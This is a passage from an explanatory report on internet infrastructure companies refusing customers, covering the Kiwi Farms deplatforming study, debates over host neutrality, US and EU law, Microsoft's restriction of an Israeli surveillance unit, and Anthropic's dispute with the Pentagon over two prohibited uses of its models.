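| Visits to all six addresses | −0.86 |
| Messages on the Telegram channels | +0.94 |
| Posts on Lolcow Farm | −0.13, not statistically significant |

Delta shows how consistently activity fell, but not by how much. It also mixes the two weeks of outages with the quieter months around them. The researchers estimated the lasting change from the daily totals after the forum recovered. Posts, threads, active users and traffic were all down by about half, although in one passage they put the fall in users at about 30%.

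The Kiwi Farms researchers had no similar forum that kept its suppliers, whereas the Parler researchers had a matched comparison group. Still, Kiwi Farms had been growing steadily until September and Lolcow Farm showed no similar drop, so the events of that autumn very probably caused the decline. The effect of the suppliers' refusals is harder to separate from that of the hack, because people who harass strangers under false names have good reason to stop posting when their email and IP addresses may have leaked.

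### Where the users went

The block at first drew more attention to the forum. Worldwide searches for it rose sevenfold, and the day after Cloudflare's announcement it had about 50% more visits and 85% more visitors than usual. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, and it lasted only a few days.

As each address failed, visitors tried the next. The day after the block, about 60% of traffic went to the Russian address, and over the following weeks it moved between four others. Discussion moved to Telegram, mainly when every address was down. On some days in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. This displacement was mostly temporary, and users returned when the forum came back online. By 22 October, nearly all traffic was again going to the main address, at about half its former volume.

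Vu and colleagues also compared the users who posted before 3 September with those who posted afterwards. They defined core members as the most active 9%, who wrote about 80% of posts.

| Group | Posted before 3 September | Posted again by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Core members | 5,159 | 2,529 (49%) |
| Casual users | 52,430 | 6,915 (13%) |

From this they conclude that about 87% of casual users left, while half the core members stayed. But the two groups together include everyone who had posted since 2013, so a person who wrote three posts in 2015 and then lost interest counts as having left after the disruption. The same problem makes core members look less loyal than they probably were. A comparison with people who had posted in, say, the three months before the campaign would have been more informative.

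The core members who stayed posted almost as often as before, about three times a day instead of 3.5, and the casual users who stayed did not post less often. So the forum shrank because people stopped coming.

The forum also gained about 1,500 newcomers. To find old members returning under new names, the researchers searched for unusual usernames that closely resembled earlier ones, and found only 83. For the first two weeks, the newcomers' scores for toxicity and for attacks on people's identity roughly doubled, to well above those of existing members. Their scores for threats peaked later, after the forum came back on 27 September. Over the next few weeks, the newcomers' scores fell to the same level as everyone else's. The block may have attracted angrier people, or new members may always start that way. The study does not compare these newcomers with people who joined in quieter years.

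Interest in the campaign faded much faster than interest in the forum. Tweets using the campaign's hashtag peaked at nearly 900 on 25 August and had almost stopped by late September. Sorrenti declared Kiwi Farms dead and said she was moving on. Meanwhile, the forum's operators posted 107 announcements on Telegram, repeatedly changed suppliers and used free software to build their own attack protection.

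The halving may not have lasted. Vu and colleagues mention that the forum at some point regained its earlier level of activity after further attacks in 2023, though they don't say for how long. From May to July 2023 it operated mainly on the dark web. Only two companies issued security certificates for Tor sites, and in May one of them, the Greek company Harica, gave three days' notice that it would revoke the forum's certificates, citing harassment connected to suicides. Harica's support staff then received threats, but also one polite message about how few alternatives the forum had. The next day Harica postponed the decision.

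### Did it help the victims?

The campaign was meant to protect people, but Vu and colleagues could not tell whether it did. They had no police reports or complaints from victims, and for legal and safety reasons they did not collect posts behind the login wall. Counting threads that reveal someone's address would give a partial measure, but they had no reliable way to check whether the information was true.

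Halving the number of posts doesn't necessarily halve the harm. If a few committed members do most of the stalking, losing casual users might make little difference to a victim. But a smaller audience may also give stalkers less encouragement, and fewer strangers would come across a victim's address. Even a week offline could be a relief to someone in hiding. The post counts show that removal failed to close the forum, but they can't show whether it helped the people it was supposed to help.

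### Why the researchers doubt that court orders would work better

When Vu and colleagues wrote, Britain was debating its Online Safety Bill, which would let the communications regulator, Ofcom, ask a court to order companies to withdraw services from a website. In their hypothetical case against Kiwi Farms, Ofcom would have to win an order against one supplier, see where the forum went, and return to court for the next. This would take months, whereas companies acting voluntarily could respond within hours. The voluntary effort only halved the forum's activity, so they expect the court process to do worse.

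They think a takedown works better when police can arrest the person who keeps rebuilding the site, as happened with the drug market Silk Road. Moon publicly condemned swatting and other crimes, which may have protected him from criminal prosecution. European human rights law would also require the authorities to show that closing the forum was necessary and proportionate, which is hard when only some members have committed crimes and the forum is likely to return.

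The prediction is plausible, but it rests on a campaign that involved no such orders. It also doesn't account for Ofcom's permanent staff, who could keep returning to court, whereas the activists lost interest within weeks, just before the forum recovered. A court could also order British access providers to block the site wherever it was hosted. The forum would stay open, but Ofcom would mostly not need to pursue each new supplier.

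### Ofcom, 4chan and the forum in 2026

The bill became the Online Safety Act 2023, and in March 2025 Ofcom began writing to foreign platforms about their duties under it. The Record reported that Kiwi Farms received a letter warning of fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The forum called the law censorship but also tried to settle the matter by blocking British users, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void And Will Make Excellent Hamster* (2026). Ofcom (2025) said that sites that had restricted British access remained on its watchlist.

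In August 2025 Moon's company, Lolcow LLC, and the company behind 4chan sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C. They argued that its demands violated their constitutional rights, since they had no staff or equipment in Britain. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because American law generally protects foreign government bodies from being sued. The extracts in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) show that he did not decide whether Ofcom had violated the companies' rights. The companies could still raise their constitutional arguments if Ofcom asked an American court to collect a fine.

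All the fines reported in the dispute are against 4chan, including £520,000 in penalties from March 2026 (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the act. Four of the sites that hadn't paid had blocked British visitors, and three were still running unchanged.

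The forums' lawyer, Preston Byrne, declared victory in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), which quotes Dawes as accepting that foreign courts may prevent Ofcom from recovering some fines. Byrne is not neutral, but the judge did note that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. Byrne expects Ofcom to ask Parliament for power to block foreign sites in Britain before an investigation rather than after one, and says a virtual private network would easily defeat such blocks.

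Kiwi Farms was still operating from the United States when Contreras ruled, four years after Prince blocked it. A British block would keep some British readers away, but people elsewhere could still use the forum to harass someone in Britain.

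## Should infrastructure companies have to serve every lawful customer?

No American law required AWS to keep Parler as a customer or Cloudflare to drop Kiwi Farms. People disagree about whether the companies should be free to make those decisions.

Suppose a forum's members collect photographs, home addresses and embarrassing old posts of people they dislike, and encourage one another to pester those people. Most of what they publish is legal in the United States. A few members commit crimes, but no court has ruled against the forum or its owner. AWS, Microsoft, Google and every other large host refuse to serve it. The owner could still look for an obscure host, or buy her own servers and find a network willing to connect them.

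### Neutrality at every layer

The Protect the Stack coalition, whose members include the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and the Tor Project, thinks the hosts should accept the forum as a customer. It says governments shouldn't make infrastructure companies police content, and companies shouldn't do so voluntarily. It allows for "rare exceptions" but doesn't list them.

The coalition worries about who else would lose service. Social networks have far more resources for moderation than infrastructure companies do, and they still make bad mistakes. While looking for opioid dealers, Instagram banned PharmacyChecker, which compares prices at online pharmacies and sells no drugs. A host knows less about the speaker and would probably do worse. It may also operate under many countries' laws, and the coalition fears it would apply the strictest one everywhere. At some layers, content decisions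 would damage the service itself. If certificate authorities revoked certificates over content, a browser's security warning would no longer reliably indicate a problem with the site's identity.

EFF has applied this principle to a real case much like the example. In 2023 Hurricane Electric, a large transit provider, appeared to be restricting service to a direct customer, Crunchbits, in order to disrupt traffic to the forum Kiwi Farms, several steps away. Hurricane didn't answer EFF's questions, so the details are uncertain. EFF had no sympathy for the forum but said Hurricane was wrong, arguing that nobody asks the electric company to cut off a house because someone inside is doing something terrible. It also expected that a network that blocked one site would struggle to refuse the next request, perhaps from the attorney general of a state that bans abortion, to block a site that raises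 money for abortions.

EFF is most concerned about services that a site needs and cannot replace. The largest transit providers fit that description better than hosts do, because there are many more hosts. But in the example, so many hosts have refused the site that hosting has become scarce for it too, so EFF's argument is stronger than it would be against one host acting alone.

Mitchell also argues that infrastructure companies should stay neutral and remove a customer only when law enforcement requires it. She points out that gore or pornography can ruin a social network for its other users, whereas a host's customers don't see one another's sites. That is mostly right, though DreamHost's other customers suffered when hackers attacked the Daily Stormer.

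She takes more seriously the objection that a company may lose business by keeping a hated customer. For domain names, she proposes that ICANN, which accredits registrars, should forbid them to put morality clauses in their contracts. A registrar could then tell angry customers that it had no choice, and they would gain nothing by switching to a competitor. This is a clever answer to boycotts, but no comparable organisation accredits web hosts.

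All these groups face the problem of how to protect the people the forum targets. EFF wants police and courts to pursue the harassers, but acknowledges that enforcement has been "sorely lacking". Police also can't do much about cruelty that is legal. If infrastructure companies stay neutral, victims therefore remain exposed to abuse until enforcement improves. Defenders of neutrality can reply that nobody has shown that removing the forum helps victims.

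### Less discretion further down the stack

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks a company's freedom to remove lawful content should depend on its place in the stack. He would give social networks wide discretion because they amplify what people post and nobody has a right to an audience. He would have access providers consider only whether content is legal, because they determine whether someone can speak or listen online. Hosts, payment companies and reverse proxies fall in between. In March 2021, two months after Parler's shutdown, Thompson published interviews with four executives at these in-between companies about what their companies should do.

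Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said people expect a service to review individual posts if it can remove them, is open to the public and carries content that tends to go viral. Cloud hosts mostly don't fit that description, but Smith thought they should still ask whether a customer makes reasonable efforts to moderate. If a site such as the social network Gab said that it didn't moderate and never would, Microsoft would not be comfortable hosting it. Smith preferred to tell such a customer before it signed up, or else give it time to move.

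Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, described a customer whose software serves many businesses, one of which breaks Google's rules. Google often can't cut off that business without cutting off the rest, so it tells its customer to deal with the problem. When a customer's conduct is lawful but troubling, and the current acceptable use policy doesn't clearly cover it, Google by default does nothing until it has revised the policy, which it reviews every six to twelve months.

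Patrick Collison of the payment company Stripe wanted infrastructure companies to leave moderation to the platforms above them, but to keep the right to drop a customer in an extreme case, provided they decide prudently and independently. After the Capitol riot, Stripe suspended the Trump campaign's accounts but let fundraising platforms that used Stripe make their own decisions. Collison said Stripe had not revoked Parler's access, which is hard to reconcile with reports that Stripe ended Parler's contract. Cloudflare's Matthew Prince suspected that companies had acted in January 2021 because of pressure, especially from their own employees, rather than civic duty.

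Thompson concluded that AWS should have raised its objections to Parler much sooner. These executives had an interest in describing their duties as modest, but the procedures they recommended are good. Parler would have had more than 31 hours' notice under Smith's approach, and would have been told which rule was about to change under Kurian's.

But this approach could leave the forum in the example with no host. Its owner refuses to moderate, so each host applying Smith's test would turn her away. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but nobody is responsible for checking whether any other host will take the forum. Collison's condition that companies decide independently doesn't solve this, because companies that have similar contracts and see the same news can easily reach the same decision without consulting one another.

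### Nugent's minimum: a right to stay on the internet

Nicholas Nugent, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, thinks the law should intervene only when private companies' refusals together exclude someone completely from the internet. In *Can a Controversial User Really Get Kicked off the Internet?*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he follows an imaginary user called Jane through four stages.

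| Stage | What companies object to | Who refuses service | What Jane can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic content moderation | Jane's conduct on one site | That site | Join another site |
| Deplatforming or no-platforming | Jane's views or conduct anywhere, including offline | One site after another | Join a sympathetic site or start her own |
| Deep deplatforming | A site's willingness to carry Jane's views | Hosts and cloud companies | Buy servers and host herself |
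| Viewpoint foreclosure | A host's willingness to carry them | Networks and the bodies that assign domain names and internet addresses | Nothing practical, short of building a new internet |

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *When Should the Law Regulate Content Moderation?*, Nugent proposes five legal rights to prevent the last stage: the rights to connect to the internet, have a public internet address, keep a stable domain name, have networks deliver one's traffic, and have readers' internet providers not block one's site. He chose these because a speaker can't create a substitute for any of them.

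Hosting is not on the list, so the large hosts could keep refusing the forum. But if its owner bought servers, a transit provider could not refuse to carry her traffic because of the forum's views. Nugent's rule would probably have stopped the Tier 1 networks from blocking Kiwi Farms in 2022, provided that site's content was lawful.

This compromise lets most companies choose their customers while ensuring that their choices don't amount to a ban, but it favours people with money and technical skill. Nugent acknowledges that servers are expensive, that many home internet contracts forbid running a website, and that most speakers couldn't manage it anyway. Joshua Moon could run his own host for Kiwi Farms, but a support group for sex workers might not be able to. The five rights also don't include protection from DDoS attacks, so a forum could have an address, a name and a network connection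 and still be knocked offline by an attack, as the Daily Stormer was after Cloudflare dropped it.

It is also unclear how close anyone has come to viewpoint foreclosure. In Nugent's most worrying example, the body that assigns internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean revoked more than 8,000 addresses from DDoS-Guard in January 2021, when DDoS-Guard was serving Parler. A researcher who campaigned against far-right sites had filed a complaint, but it alleged that DDoS-Guard had obtained the addresses through a shell company in Belize, so the decision didn't depend on Parler's views. A better example is incels.me, a forum for "involuntary celibates". The company that runs all names ending in .me took that name away in 2018, and no other registrar could restore it, though the forum could still have used a name with another ending.

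Nugent (2023), in *Social Media Isn't a Public Function, but Maybe the Internet Is*, also offers a constitutional argument in case legislatures do nothing, starting from *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946). Police had arrested Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, for preaching on the streets of a town owned by a shipbuilding company. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected her even though the streets were private property. Nugent sees a parallel in the internet, which the federal government sponsored in its early years and then handed over to private companies until no public part was left in which to speak.

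Courts would probably reject this argument. Since *Marsh*, the Supreme Court has limited the doctrine to functions the state has traditionally and exclusively performed, such as running elections. Nugent concedes that nothing on the internet meets that standard now, and that someone excluded from the internet can still speak in parks and in print. In a 2019 case about public-access television, the Court said merely hosting other people's speech is not such a function. A statute creating the five rights would be much more likely to succeed.

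### Freedom to refuse

After Parler's shutdown, some scholars, including the law professor Richard Epstein, proposed treating parts of the internet as common carriers, and Ramzanali and Rajan have since proposed neutrality rules for AI models. The centre-right American Action Forum argues against common carriage in *Consequences of Classifying Elements of the Internet as a Common Carrier*. It says that common carriage makes sense for a natural monopoly and that hosting isn't one, since Parler found another host. It also argues that regulation would raise costs for new companies, which would protect the large companies that people are worried about.

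The Cato Institute adds that private refusals do less damage than government pressure, because a niche provider can take on a customer that others refuse, while a legal threat frightens niche providers too. Gab, for example, lost its host, registrar and payment processors in 2018 after a man announced on the site that he was "going in" minutes before he murdered eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue. Epik had Gab back online after about a week.

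A fair amount of evidence supports this argument, since every site discussed so far eventually found another supplier. But the same few companies, mainly Epik, DDoS-Guard and VanwaTech, provided much of the replacement service, and they depended on suppliers that could also refuse. According to Cato, six other hosting firms reportedly turned Parler down. Even Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, was uneasy, saying that the real check on Twitter's power had been that people it banned could go elsewhere, until the infrastructure companies acted.

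The American Action Forum attributes such shared refusals to similar contracts and the same social pressures. That may be correct, but the online forum in the example still has no large host, whether or not the hosts form a monopoly. Its owner has to hope that a small host will take the risk. The think tank's warning about regulatory costs is also plausible, although it gives no estimate. A rule that applied only to the largest hosts would spare most newcomers those costs.

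A company can also defend a refusal by arguing that nobody should have to work for people they find repugnant. Mitchell, who favours neutrality, accepts that Google and Cloudflare were exercising their freedom of association when they dropped the Daily Stormer. This argument is strongest for a small host whose owner knows her customers, particularly if a forum she hosts has harassed her. It is weaker for AWS, which lets customers sign up automatically and has never met most of them.

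A person can believe that companies should have a right to refuse customers and still want them to use it sparingly. *Cloudflare Can Cancel Service to Terrible Websites Like Kiwi Farms*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, accepts Cloudflare's right to drop the forum but argues that online speech in general suffers as infrastructure companies abandon neutrality.

### Continuing to serve is also a decision

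Some critics don't accept that a company can be neutral. The SPLC, in a 2017 article that Mitchell cites, accused Cloudflare of "optimizing" content for at least 48 hate sites in Europe. A host that has read the complaints about a forum and renews its contract anyway is knowingly helping to keep the forum online, and it is responsible for that choice even if it calls the choice neutral.

Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, draws a useful distinction between sellers and service providers in copyright. A company that sells video recorders knows that some buyers will misuse them, but not which ones, and its involvement ends with the sale. A service provider has a continuing relationship with its customer, so it can stop helping once it learns what that particular customer is doing.

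This weakens EFF's comparison with an electric company. An electric company generally has a legal duty to supply its customers, so nobody infers that it approves of them. Most hosts have no such duty, so they can't easily claim that they have no choice. A common-carrier law would let them make that claim, but a voluntary neutrality policy would not, because the company could change it at any time.

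But a host that is responsible for its decision might still reasonably keep the forum, because it expects the users to regroup elsewhere or fears what governments would ask for next. It would then have to defend those predictions and could not simply say that content is none of its business. This seems right, and it makes the case for neutrality harder to make but doesn't defeat it.

### Could a legislature make hosts carry the forum?

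An American law requiring hosts to serve the forum would face a First Amendment challenge, because companies have speech rights. The closest Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice*, from July 2024. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. One appeals court had blocked most of Florida's law, while another had upheld Texas's law. All nine justices agreed to set aside both rulings, because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover.

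Justice Kagan, joined by four other justices, then gave the lower courts some guidance. She wrote that Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's home page combine other people's posts into the company's own product, and that deciding what to leave out is part of making it. A state may not override those choices to achieve a better balance of opinions. She suggested that delivering direct messages might involve less editorial choice than curating a feed, but the Court didn't decide how the laws applied to such services.

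She also distinguished two earlier cases. In 1980 the Court had let California require a shopping centre to admit people collecting signatures, and in 2006 it had let Congress require law schools to admit military recruiters. Neither requirement interfered with the shopping centre's or the law schools' own message. A large cloud host looks more like the shopping centre than like Facebook, because it doesn't arrange its customers' websites into a feed, and visitors to the forum would rarely know who hosted it.

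AWS could argue that its acceptable use policy expresses its values and that excluding the forum is part of that expression. But almost any company could say the same of its contract terms, so accepting the argument would defeat nearly every duty to serve. A host that publicly accepted only churches would have a much better claim that its choice of customers is expressive. *Moody* probably leaves room for a law requiring large, general-purpose hosts to serve all lawful customers, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on one. The American Action Forum wrote before *Moody* that such laws would conflict with court rulings on internet speech. That now looks right for social media feeds but less certain for hosts.

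Section 230 would also be an obstacle for a state, because its protection for removals overrides conflicting state law. Congress could amend it. The rights Nugent proposes would probably be easier to defend than a duty to host, since delivering traffic expresses even less of a company's own message than hosting does.

### The end of federal net neutrality rules

Net neutrality applies a narrower version of the same idea to internet access providers. In April 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules that barred these providers from blocking or slowing lawful content and from charging websites for faster delivery. A federal appeals court in Cincinnati struck the rules down on 2 January 2025.

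The case depended on how the law classifies internet access. The FCC may impose common-carrier duties on a "telecommunications service" but not on an "information service". Earlier courts had deferred to the FCC's view, which changed with the party in power. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so the judges in Cincinnati interpreted the statute themselves and decided that internet access is an information service. The advocacy groups that had defended the rules announced in August 2025 that they would not appeal to the Supreme Court. A future FCC would struggle to restore the rules unless Congress changed the law.

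California and several other states have net neutrality laws, and the EU has required access providers to treat traffic equally since 2016. But the United States has no federal rule, and in most of the country an access provider may block a lawful site if it tells its customers. Nugent mentions a small Idaho provider that said in January 2021, when there was also no federal rule, that it would block Facebook and Twitter by default because they had banned Trump.

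The federal rules would not have helped the forum find a host. They covered the service that homes and businesses buy to get online and expressly excluded hosting, content delivery networks and the internet backbone. They would only have stopped readers' access providers from blocking the forum once it was online.

Even these rules exempted companies that openly sold a filtered service. When an appeals court in Washington considered an earlier version in 2017, two of its judges explained that the rules bound only providers that offered customers access to the whole internet. A duty to host might need a similar exception to survive a First Amendment challenge, and hosts could then refuse the forum by advertising themselves as selective.

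### *Cox v. Sony* and customers who break the law

A company may also drop a customer because it fears being held liable for what the customer does. In March 2026 the Supreme Court greatly reduced the risk of liability for customers' copyright infringement.

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, Sony and other music companies sent it more than 163,000 notices that subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, and its policy was to cut them off after 13 notices. In that period it cut off only 32 for infringement, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

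All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about particular infringers and keeping them as customers isn't enough. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson would have left open other forms of liability, such as aiding and abetting, but found the evidence against Cox too weak.

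The ruling weakens one of the few American laws that encourage providers to cut customers off. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects internet companies from copyright damages if, among other things, they have a policy of terminating repeat infringers. Sotomayor thought access providers now faced so little risk of liability that they would stop trying to qualify for this protection. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) that Congress could respond by making the act's requirements mandatory. It also expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies whose users infringe copyright.

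Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling protects hosts. National Law Review's *Knowledge Is Not Enough* (2026) calls it a landmark for any business that provides internet-connected services. But a host stores the infringing copy and can often remove it, whereas the download had already happened by the time Cox received a notice. The 1998 act reflects this difference by requiring hosts, but not access providers, to take down infringing material after a valid notice if they want its protection.

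Lower courts have already let some claims proceed despite *Cox*, at least at the stage where judges assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a photographer who said Twitter had ignored more than 100 of his takedown notices. The judge let the case continue because Cox, by contrast, had tried to discourage infringement. In another case, authors accused the chip maker NVIDIA of giving customers scripts to download a dataset that contained pirated books. The judge thought the scripts might have no lawful use, even though NVIDIA's wider AI software plainly had some. Baker Botts' *A Crack In The Door That Cox Communications Slammed Shut* (2026) treats a California judge's November 2026 order in the clothing brand Stussy's case against the retailer Shein as a sign that platforms remain at risk if they actively promote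 infringing goods.

For the forum in the example, *Cox* matters if members post their victims' photographs or writing without permission. In 2023 an appeals court let Russell Greer, whom Kiwi Farms users had mocked for years, sue Moon over copies of his book and song. Moon had refused Greer's request to remove them and had published the request so that users could ridicule it. Moon's conduct might still count as encouraging infringement after *Cox*. A host that simply kept the forum as a customer would be much safer, though a victim could still send it a takedown notice for material on its servers.

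*Cox* does not directly cover harassment, but Section 230 already protects hosts from most claims over it. Together, these laws leave an American host largely free to keep or drop the forum. The host will seldom be held liable for continuing to serve it, but that doesn't refute the claim that continuing is a choice.

### How the European Union treats conduits, caches and hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, also leaves companies free to choose their customers, but it gives them different reasons to act depending on the technical service they provide.

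| Category | Examples | When the company can become liable for a customer's illegal content |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit | Access and transit providers, domain name services | It starts the transmission, chooses who receives it or alters it |
| Caching | Content delivery networks, reverse proxies | It keeps its temporary copy after learning that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered its removal |
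| Hosting | Web hosts, cloud storage, social networks | It knows about the illegal content and doesn't act promptly |

Suppose a French woman complains about a post on the forum that threatens to kill her. A cloud host that receives a clear notice and does nothing may become liable, so it would probably tell the forum to remove the post or lose its service. A reverse proxy with the same complaint could usually wait for a court or the host to act. The law therefore puts more pressure on companies closer to the content, much as Thompson recommends. A court can still order any of these companies to stop an infringement, and none has a general duty to monitor its customers.

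The act also regulates how companies refuse customers. All three kinds of company must explain in their terms what they restrict, and must enforce those terms objectively, proportionately and with regard for freedom of expression. A host that suspends or terminates a customer over content must normally give its reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. Reverse proxies don't have this last duty, but under the other rules Prince would still find it hard to defend dropping the Daily Stormer, which he admitted he did partly because he was in a bad mood.

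These protections help a customer that already has a contract. The forum in the example would get much less from them, because a host that turns it away at the start isn't restricting an existing customer and doesn't have to give reasons.

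## Microsoft, Anthropic and military customers

A supplier can refuse a use it objects to and keep selling the customer everything else. This does less damage than excluding the customer, but it works only if the supplier can find out what the customer is doing and the customer accepts that the supplier may set limits. Microsoft had trouble finding out what an Israeli military unit was doing when it restricted the unit in September 2025. A few months later, Anthropic tried to keep two limits on the Pentagon's use of its models and had trouble getting the Pentagon to accept that it could set them. Neither customer was under sanctions, so both suppliers were applying their own rules.

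### Microsoft and the recorded phone calls

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military spy agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The report came from a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, two publications that cover Israel and the Palestinians. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to a later Guardian article reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Sources in the unit recalled an internal slogan, "A million calls an hour". Officers could play back and analyse the calls of people across Gaza and the West Bank.

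Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring, after employees complained. Microsoft (2025) said in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with Microsoft software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. But the recordings were in a Microsoft data centre, so neither limit explains why Microsoft didn't find them in its first review.

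After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on 25 September that the company had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. He said Microsoft's standard terms prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, Microsoft had summarised its rules more loosely, as banning uses that harm people or affect them in ways the law forbids. If the written terms were no more specific, the ministry could have argued that the ban on surveillance was a matter of interpretation. However, Smith said Microsoft had insisted on the principle for more than 20 years.

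### An investigation that never opened the files

Microsoft promises customers that it won't read their content in this kind of inquiry, so the investigators used the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, but usage records can't show whether a file contains a recorded phone call.

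Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft therefore relied on the newspaper's account of the files' contents and on business records that supported "elements" of that account. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticises the inquiry for never examining the data itself.

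Microsoft cut off the ministry without seeing the material it objected to, so a defender of the ministry could make the same complaint. But according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company discussed the suspension with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, which made the procedure fairer than the complaint suggests. The summary does not mention any evidence from the ministry in reply.

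The ministry kept access to most of what it bought from Microsoft, including software, professional services, other Azure services and AI tools such as translation. Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

### The data had probably already left

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's first report, about seven weeks before Smith's announcement. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to put them on AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions, so the destination is unconfirmed.

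An Israeli security official told the Associated Press, in a report carried by SecurityWeek, that the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. An official would probably say this regardless, but the early transfer makes the claim believable. The surveillance probably continued after Microsoft stopped supplying a system that it thought broke its rules.

No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign led by Microsoft workers, wanted the company to end all its ties to the Israeli military. One practical argument for doing so is that the military had hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and the unit might move its surveillance work to one of them. Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would prevent this, and a supplier that doesn't read its customers' files can't easily detect such a move. Ending every subscription would have solved that problem, but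 it would also have withdrawn services such as protection against cyberattacks, which nobody had linked to the surveillance.

When the inquiry ended in June 2026, Microsoft announced that it would review national security contracts more strictly before signing them and look more closely at employees who hold other countries' security clearances (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). Such employees may know things about a customer that they can't tell their managers. The company had also opened a channel for employees to report misuse of its technology anonymously. These changes could help Microsoft learn about the next case before it appears in the press, without reading anyone's files.

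### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what happened next, most of which neither side disputed. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select a target and launch a strike on its own. With those prohibitions in place, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and, in July 2025, gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

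That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

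The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful military uses were too dangerous. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. It is reasonable for a military to object to this, because a commander might need an answer in the middle of an attack.

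Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential.

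Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

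On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designations. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court on 9 March. Challenges under the broader law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

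| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which covers the military's national security systems | Section 4713, part of a 2018 act on federal purchasing |
| Who might create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| How | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
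| Other actions challenged | Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | None |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

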